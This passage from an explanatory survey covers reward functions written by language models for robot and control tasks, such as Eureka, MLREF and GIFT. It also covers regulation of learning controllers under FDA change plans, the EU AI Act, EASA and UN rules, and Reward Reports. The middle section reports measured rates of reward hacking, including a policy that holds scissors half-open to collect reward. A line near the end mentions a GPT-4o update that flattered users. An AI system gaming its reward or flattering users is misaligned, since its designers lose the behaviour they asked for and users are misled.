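The agent's main advantage was on the longer humanoid tasks, where there are more wrong ways to reach the goal. However, another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rated how well the behaviour matched the instruction, and no human checked its ratings. Two models from the same company may overlook the same faults. S is also a learned judgement, so it can be wrong about behaviour unlike anything in the judge's training data, as the preference-trained rewards in the last section were.

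### Reusing parts of a reward

Eureka rewrites the whole function in each round and can lose a part that worked. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, keep a pool of small reward modules m₁, m₂ and so on, and build each reward as a weighted sum:

R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K

Each weight combines the language model's assessment of the module with the correlation between the module's reward and the policy's performance during training. If every new version does clearly worse than the best so far, the system goes back to the previous pool.

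Liu and colleagues tested MLREF on 17 simulated tasks against Eureka and *RF-Agent* (2026), which arranges past attempts in a tree and extends the most promising branches. All three methods had similar training budgets. MLREF's average score was 25.2% above the better rival's on seven tasks classed as locomotion and 6.6% above it on ten manipulation tasks. MLREF scored below Eureka on seven of the ten manipulation tasks, and its higher average came from large gains on the other three (stacking blocks, pouring from a kettle and lifting a pot).

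### Terms that sound relevant

A reward term can correlate with success without helping to cause it. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. For lifting a pot with two hands, a language model may reward the pot's upward speed, which fluctuates so much during contact that the policy never learns to lift. For opening scissors, it may reward how far open they are at each step, so the policy holds them slightly open and collects reward until time runs out. Potential-based shaping would remove that incentive by rewarding changes in openness instead.

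Yang and colleagues measured how often generated reward functions fail on 20 simulated dexterity tasks for a pair of robot hands. Of the reward functions Eureka generated, 21.2% led to collapsed training, where reward and success both stayed near zero, and another 10.4% led to reward hacking. The rates for URDP, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, were 12.6% and 4.7%. Yang and colleagues give no matching percentages for their new method.

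These percentages appear to cover all the generated functions, not only the ones a search would keep. If so, they overstate how often a user would end up with a hacked reward. F reveals when a policy earns many points without ever opening the scissors, and the search then discards that reward function after one wasted training run. F would not, however, have revealed that the package was thrown.

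To find misleading terms in advance, Yang and colleagues trained 4,200 policies with different weights on reward components from earlier searches on 14 of the tasks. Varying the weights deliberately gave evidence of cause and effect, as BCOOLER's experiments with pump settings did. They used the results to build a graph of which quantities influence success. When the language model then writes a reward for a new task, it is instructed to set a term's coefficient to zero if the graph has no path from that term to success.

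On the six remaining tasks, these rewards gave an average success rate of 0.85 without any revision. When the language model instead inferred the graph from the task description, the rate was 0.09. The experiments therefore provided information that was missing from the model's general knowledge.

Preparing the new method took about 50 hours on eight data-centre processors. A Eureka search needed four rounds of revision per task, each taking about an hour on the same hardware, so the new method would start to save time after about 13 tasks. The new method can use only the quantities in its pool, which does not cover liquids or soft objects.

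The method's real-robot test checked whether its rewards scored successful attempts higher than failed ones. People remotely operated a robot through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks, so the test involved no learned policy. The successful attempt scored higher in 96.5% of pairs on average, compared with 53.9% for rewards that a language model wrote without the graph and 50% for guessing.

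### Writing a reward without running anything

All these searches identify bad rewards by training policies on them, which is not an option for drug treatment in intensive care. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this training by learning feature weights from comparisons between invented runs, using the method described in the section on driving. To choose the features, one language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. In their exchange, the models list what different people might want, identify which of those things the available data can measure, and write code for each.

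The researchers tested the rewards on simulators of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic. They compared rewards by rank correlation, the share of pairs of runs that two rewards put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In one insulin test, a language model received a realistic description of the objectives. The reward it wrote directly had a correlation of 0.27 with the true reward, while the reward from the new method had a correlation of 0.85. If there are no ties, the two rewards agreed with the true reward on about 64% and 93% of pairs, respectively.

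Direct prompting didn't improve with a longer description written by another model that could see the true reward's code, and the correlation was 0.21. These models seem better at identifying what matters than at turning it into numerical weights. The new method did worse than direct prompting in one traffic test, though. The study compared rankings and did not train policies on the rewards.

### When the reward meets an unseen state

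After training, a robot needs its reward function only if it uses the reward to plan or to keep learning, instead of running a fixed policy. The reward must then give sensible values in states that did not occur in training. Reward code can fail here because it usually reads exact positions and contact forces from the simulator, which a real robot may be unable to measure.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) studies the problem in rewards learned from demonstrations. A person shows a robot how to pack a bag for an art class by putting in a paintbrush, and the robot learns a reward for packing paintbrushes. Before the next class, the table holds modelling clay, a dish scrubber and a toothbrush. The person would want the robot to pack the clay, but the reward may give all three objects arbitrary values.

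In another example, the reward is already wrong during training. A person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. This behaviour fits both "avoid laptops" and "keep liquids away from things that water can damage". CoinRun's levels were similarly ambiguous between the coin and the right-hand wall.

One could give each new object the value of the most similar familiar one, but the result depends on what "similar" means. The scrubber looks most like a paintbrush, and the toothbrush has the most similar name. GIFT uses the person's intent instead:

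1. A language model compares the demonstrations with movements that ignore the person's preference, such as the shortest path, and describes the difference as an intent, for example "pack art supplies".
2. For each new object, a language model decides whether the object matters under that intent. If it does, the robot treats it as the training object with the same role. If not, the robot treats it as a distraction.
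3. The original reward scores the result.

With ξ for a new sequence of states and f for the substitution in step 2, the reward becomes

R′(ξ) = R(f(ξ))

R itself does not change. The clay takes the paintbrush's place and earns what the paintbrush earned.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. Given two sequences of movements, GIFT more often identified the one a person would prefer than methods based on appearance or names did. It beat the next best method by 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the two easier ones. They also tested it with a physical Franka robot arm, using demonstrations on the arm and movements it could carry out. Its reward favoured packing the clay and, in a second task, putting a valuable phone in a drawer.

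GIFT can still infer the wrong intent. If the person meant "set aside painting supplies", watercolours belong in the bag and clay does not, but a demonstration with a paintbrush also fits a broader intent that includes clay. GIFT does not measure confidence in its inferences or ask the person when confidence is low. The researchers gave it descriptions of the objects, so the tests did not show whether it could recognise clay through a camera.

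### What people still have to supply

Each method moves the human contribution somewhere else:

| Method | What people supply | Simulated tests | Tests with real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | A success measure | 29 tasks | None |
| Lee and colleagues | An instruction | 16 tasks | None |
| Liu and colleagues | A success measure | 17 tasks | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Success measures for the practice tasks | 20 hand tasks and 3 arm tasks | Scoring recordings of a human-operated robot |
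| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | A description of the objectives | 3 simulators, rankings only | None |
| Amin and colleagues | Demonstrations | 4 tasks | Scoring movements of an arm |

Having a language model write the reward code is practical because it can quickly draft rewards for both a quadruped and a robot hand, without a specialist in either. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) points out that finished code also needs no further calls to the language model during training, whereas having a model judge every step would be slow and expensive. People can also inspect and correct the code, which they can't easily do with a reward stored in a neural network.

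The approach may also separate hints from results. Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues audited mixed the two. When a language model writes the hints, a designer can state the result in F without worrying whether an algorithm could learn from it.

But the loop is still trial and error and requires many full training runs, as *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes. According to *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), the language model usually has to infer which incentive caused a failure. *MAPL* (2026) finds that people still do substantial manual tuning on complex robot tasks.

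Knox and colleagues' objection to manual tuning also applies here, because the search selects a reward for one algorithm, one simulator and one length of training. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed parts of their system. The weakened versions often chose rewards that scored well in the search, with 3,000 rounds of training, but worse in the final test, with 20,000. The full system avoided this on the three tasks they checked.

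Knox and colleagues allow trial and error when it adjusts only the hints and the true reward stays fixed. Eureka meets that condition if F is the true objective. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) goes further by training the reward-writing model on the scores of the policies its rewards produce, which makes the choice of F matter even more.

Hardly anyone would dispute F for a pair of scissors, but in the earlier cases people disagreed about F or could not state it. The building managers could not say what a degree of overheating was worth, and sepsis researchers disagree about whether to count survival at 90 days or at discharge. A language model can write working code for either survival measure in seconds, but the researchers would still not know which measure was right.

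## Legal rules for controllers that learn

A regulator usually approves a product in a fixed form for a stated use. The manufacturer tests one version of a ventilator or an aircraft part, submits the results and sells copies of that version. A learning controller may change after the tests and may operate in conditions that nobody tested.

A hypothetical company sells a program that recommends hourly vasopressor doses for adults in septic shock, using a policy learned from hospital records. Every Sunday the company retrains the policy on the past week's patients and sends the new version to every hospital that uses it. After a year, doctors have used 53 versions, and the regulator has examined one of them.

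### Change control plans for American medical devices

McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that medical device makers in the United States generally have to submit a new application when a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker of the dosing program could therefore have to submit one every week.

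In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), follows a first final version from December 2024. Baumhardt (2025) writes in *Small Change* that the most noteworthy change from the draft was to cover AI software in general, not only machine learning. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it has to persuade the FDA another way.

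A plan has three parts. The right-hand column shows what the dosing company might write.

| Part | Purpose | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Lists each planned change | Retrain every week on new adult patients; keep the inputs, dose range and reward the same |
| Modification protocol | Sets out the data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and release procedure | Test each version on reserved patient records; release it only if no patient group does worse by more than a set margin |
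| Impact assessment | Weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | Large hospitals supply most of the data, so a new version may suit small hospitals less well |

The company cannot use the plan to change what the device is for, so it would need a new application to treat children. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) suggests that plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. Plans are optional, though, and the cleared sepsis warning tool has none on record.

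### What a weekly test can prove

A change control plan suits software that reads X-rays. The manufacturer can reserve a set of images with known diagnoses and score every new version on it. The dosing program can't be tested this way, because hospital records don't show what another dose would have done.

Suppose, generously, that experts could look at any recommendation and recognise a serious error. If a test on n independent patients finds none, the highest error rate p that remains plausible at the 95% level satisfies

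(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. To show that fewer than one patient in 1,000 would receive a seriously wrong recommendation, the company needs about 3,000 patients without an error. If its hospitals treat 200 such patients a week, collecting them takes 15 weeks, and by then the policy has changed 15 times.

The company could reuse the same reserved patients every week. But each harmful version then gets its own chance to pass by luck. If the test wrongly passes a harmful version 5% of the time, and the company tests ten harmful versions in a year, the chance that at least one gets through is

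1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

if the errors are independent.

Testing whether patients would live longer is harder still, because it requires off-policy evaluation. Sun and Tang's roughly 2,750 test stays had an effective sample size of only 47 when their policy made decisions every hour. With 47 patients, the calculation above could not rule out an error rate of 6%.

All these figures also hold only if future patients resemble the test patients. The FDA expects test data to represent the people the device is meant for, which pushes the company to include small hospitals and elderly patients. No test set can represent a new infection that reaches the hospitals next winter, so the company depends on monitoring and a rule for withdrawing a version quickly.

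### The European dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The dosing program would count as high-risk because it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale.

Those duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates:

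| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay came mainly because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. Until August 2028, the dosing program needs approval only under European medical-device law. Fewer AI Act duties may apply by then, because the European Commission can limit particular duties where the safety law covering a product already gives equivalent protection.

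The amendment also changes which controllers are covered. Software has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only optimises performance or improves efficiency has none. BCOOLER was built to save electricity, so it would have no safety function, even though it cooled a building with a clinic in it. A European version of the I-24 system would probably have one, because the Act covers safety components in road traffic and the Tennessee department wanted fewer crashes. The classification therefore depends partly on how the provider describes the true objective, and providers have some incentive to understate any safety aim.

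### Four duties under the AI Act

**Risk management.** Article 9 requires the company to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of the system's intended use (quoted in Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). The company must also consider foreseeable misuse, test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, and revise the analysis as data come in from hospitals. A type of patient can be foreseeable even if it is missing from the training records. For example, if the data include no transplant patients but some customers are transplant centres, the company has to deal with that gap.

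Article 15 of the Act requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. Backup plans are one accepted way to achieve this. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy. The Act sets no numerical threshold for a dosing policy and doesn't list the kinds of unusual patients on whom the company must test it. Much is therefore left to the delayed standards.

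**Feedback loops.** The same article requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The dosing program has this problem from its first week. Suppose doctors used to give a low dose to half the patients in a certain state and a high dose to the other half. The program recommends the high dose, and doctors follow it 95% of the time. If 40 patients a week are in that state, only two of them now receive the low dose, and those two probably differ from the rest in some way that made a doctor overrule the program. Retraining on these records will tend to confirm the high dose whether or not it is better. BCOOLER's engineers solved a similar problem by experimenting, which the dosing company could do only within a clinical trial.

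Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. If the program controlled the drug pump directly, a stop button that cut off the drug would be dangerous, because blood pressure could collapse within minutes. A safe stop would have to keep the drug running at the last dose and call a nurse.

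### Changes that need a new assessment

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance with the duties above or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 exempts changes to a learning system if the provider specified them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This exemption is close to the American plan but is not divided into the same three parts.

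| Change to the dosing program | United States | EU AI Act from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly retraining with the same reward | Allowed if the plan covers it and the new version passes the tests | Allowed if the first assessment covered it |
| A larger penalty for a patient's death | New application if the plan omits it and it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance |
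| Treating children as well as adults | New application | New assessment |
| Controlling the pump instead of advising a doctor | Almost certainly a new application | Almost certainly a new assessment |

European medical-device law also applies, so a change that the AI Act exempts may still need approval from the body that assessed the device.

Under a transitional rule, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarifies this grace period. A company that sold its dosing program in 2027 and then stopped updating it could stay outside the Act for years. It is less clear whether weekly retraining counts as a significant design change, so a cautious company might stop retraining to avoid the question.

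### Aviation has only begun to cover reinforcement learning

The AI Act's duties mostly don't apply directly to aircraft. The Act requires aviation law to take account of them, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the rules. These rules start from the *operational domain*, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The developer must show that the training and test data represent that range, check the trained model separately from the finished software, and give evidence that performance on the data will carry over to new cases. EASA calls this *learning assurance*. Ordinary aviation software doesn't need it because engineers can trace each line of code to a written requirement.

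EASA's guidance of March 2024 covered *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers, and some *unsupervised learning*, in which a model finds patterns without those answers. It left reinforcement learning to a later edition. Aviation grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effect would be minor. At first, EASA would accept supervised learning only at levels C and D, and unsupervised learning only at D.

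The formal rules are at an earlier stage than the guidance. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which again cover supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that reinforcement learning will follow, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect the general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation.

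EASA (2026) then published a draft third edition of the guidance, which extends it to reinforcement learning and to systems that act without a person present. Comments closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA (2026) still described the draft as a proposal in a September paper for Asian and Pacific authorities. An engineer who wants to certify a policy trained by reinforcement learning therefore has draft guidance but no specific rules.

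A method that relies on representative data is hard to apply to reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the developer can compare a fixed data set with the operational domain. A reinforcement learner produces its own data, so a policy that avoids steep descents in training will supply few examples of them. The developer must also show that the simulator is representative, including in states that only a poor policy would reach. The Abu Dhabi drone's simulator predicted lap times well but was poor at predicting crashes, which matter most to a safety regulator.

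The agency states that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments" (quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*). Developers retrain offline, and each new version goes through a controlled and documented change. This rule would not in itself forbid the dosing program's weekly updates, because the company retrains on its own computers, but certifying 52 changes a year would be a heavy burden. Oralytics also updated weekly, but its whole learning procedure was registered as part of a clinical trial, an option that aviation does not offer for passenger flights.

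The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers, and that systems whose reasoning nobody can trace are unsuitable for safety-critical work. It also warned that an AI system at the edge of its operational domain may stop answering or invent an answer without warning. For a dosing program, an invented answer is more serious, because a doctor will notice a missing one. A developer can reduce the risk by checking that each patient's measurements fall within the training range before passing them to the policy. That check would not have helped the patient with advanced lung cancer in Ji and colleagues' study, because the diagnosis was not among the inputs.

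### Safety cases and monitoring on the road

The United Nations rules for automated driving rely more on the manufacturer's safety argument and on oversight after sale. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's attention. It includes conventional tests, such as reacting to a car that cuts in, but also requires the manufacturer to show an auditor how it finds hazards, why the remaining risk is acceptable, and how it will monitor cars on the road. Manufacturers must report critical incidents to the approval authority and correct safety gaps they discover.

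A companion rule, Regulation 156, requires the manufacturer to have an audited process for deciding whether a software update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must get the approval extended before sending the update to cars. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, due for a vote in June 2026, would extend the same approach beyond motorway lanes and centre it on a *safety case*.

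A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For the dosing program, the top claim might be that it causes no more harm than unaided doctors. The supporting claims would be that the reward reflects patients' interests, that the training records cover the intended patients, that the software rejects patients outside that range, and that a bad version would be withdrawn within days. An auditor can challenge each claim separately. None of the three parts of a change control plan requires the claim about the reward.

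*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments, to reinforcement learning. Its running example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding with anything. The developer repeats the steps and revises the argument as the system changes. A small vehicle with a clear goal is an easy test, and the claim about the reward would be much harder to support for a system that treats septic shock.

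Safety cases handle unforeseen conditions better than a fixed list of tests because the manufacturer has to explain how it looked for them. But they depend on the auditor's skill, and a company that wants approval has a strong incentive to write a persuasive argument.

### Who has to explain the reward

None of these regimes requires a company to publish its reward function. The FDA's plan has no section for the reward function, although a reviewer could reasonably ask about it as part of the retraining method. The AI Act, by contrast, requires the technical file to state "what the system is designed to optimise for" and give the reasons for key design choices. The assessment body and the authorities can read this file, but doctors and patients have no general right to see it.

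A truthful entry can also be uninformative. A company could describe the OVISS reward as optimising survival and stable circulation, but only someone who saw the numbers would notice that its small rewards could outweigh a death.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes documenting reinforcement learning systems in a Reward Report. The report has six sections: basic details, the intent behind the optimisation, the institutions and people affected, the implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance. In it, designers explain where each term of the reward came from and how they scaled the terms against one another. They also list the measures they monitor but chose to leave out of the reward, and the cases of reward hacking they know of in the same field.

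The report's questions about change rest on three kinds of feedback, which the dosing program illustrates:

- *Control feedback* runs from state to action. Blood pressure falls, and the policy recommends a higher dose.
- *Behaviour feedback* runs from data to policy. Last week's patients change this week's recommendations.
- *Exogenous feedback* changes the surroundings. Junior doctors who always follow the program never learn to set doses themselves, so they become worse at spotting its errors.

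The AI Act's rule on feedback loops deals with the second kind of feedback but hardly covers the third, exogenous feedback, which lies outside anything the program measures. Gilbert and colleagues consider some exogenous feedback unavoidable, because no reward or planning horizon can include every effect on the world, and they want designers to revisit the report as such effects appear.

The part that most distinguishes a Reward Report from other AI documentation is its log of changes. For the dosing program, some invented entries might read:

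| Date | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| March | Penalty for death raised from 20 to 250 points | Small rewards could outweigh a death |
| June | Points for lower norepinephrine doses removed | The policy was starting vasopressin in almost everybody |
| September | No change to the reward; retraining paused for two weeks | One hospital had changed its blood-pressure monitors |

The designers also name events that trigger a review ahead of schedule, such as a measure crossing a safety threshold or an audit request from a patients' group with the power to make one.

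Gilbert and colleagues' main example was BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with users' feedback. They wrote their report on it from Meta's published material and correspondence with the designers. The report raised questions that the existing documents did not settle, including how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline. Their other examples covered a game-playing program, film recommendations and simulated traffic control. Gilbert and colleagues put the reports in a public repository and invited others to contribute.

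None of the rules described here requires a Reward Report, and companies seem unlikely to publish reward weights that competitors could copy. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update contained much of what a Reward Report would, but it appeared only after the model had begun flattering users. Filing the reports with a regulator would protect trade secrets better, but it would exclude outside readers who might ask why a lower drug dose earns points.

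### Freezing a policy or letting it adapt

The argument for frozen policies is that the version in use is the one that was tested and approved. Investigators can reproduce its decisions after an accident, two hospitals with the same software get the same advice, and auditors need to check it only once. Retraining can also introduce errors, for instance when a faulty monitor corrupts a week of data.

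Behdin and colleagues hold that a policy's surroundings change even if the policy doesn't. Doctors adopt new antibiotics and hospitals replace their sensors, so a dosing policy from 2026 gradually stops fitting the patients it treats. Freezing the policy would preserve the version that regulators tested, but their test results would go out of date.

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that drift adds d serious errors a week for each week since the last update. An update removes the drift, but with probability p it is harmful and causes H errors before anybody notices. With T weeks between updates, the average number of extra errors per week is

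dT/2 + pH/T

and it is lowest when

T = √(2pH/d)

With invented values of d = 0.1, p = 2% and H = 50, the best interval is about four and a half weeks:

| Weeks between updates | Errors a week from drift | Errors a week from bad updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 52 | 2.60 | 0.02 | 2.62 |

If medicine changed ten times more slowly, the best interval would be 14 weeks. If better monitoring caught a bad update after a quarter as many errors, the best interval would be just over two weeks. The formula requires values for d, p and H, which nobody knows for a new product. It still suggests that regulators should demand good monitoring before they allow frequent updates. It also suggests that weekly retraining suits a website better than an intensive care unit, because a website's operators can detect a bad update within hours and reverse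 it easily.

Limits on a controller's actions can stay fixed even when its policy changes. The federal rule on road signs that the I-24 system follows caps each step down at 10 mph, whichever version of the policy is running. A dosing program could have a similar ceiling on the dose and on how fast it may rise. The company could then retrain the policy within the ceiling, and a regulator could check the ceiling once. But a ceiling cannot stop a policy from giving too little, and learned sepsis policies have tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. A minimum dose would catch some of those errors but would also force treatment on recovering patients, so the minimum would have to depend on the patient's state.
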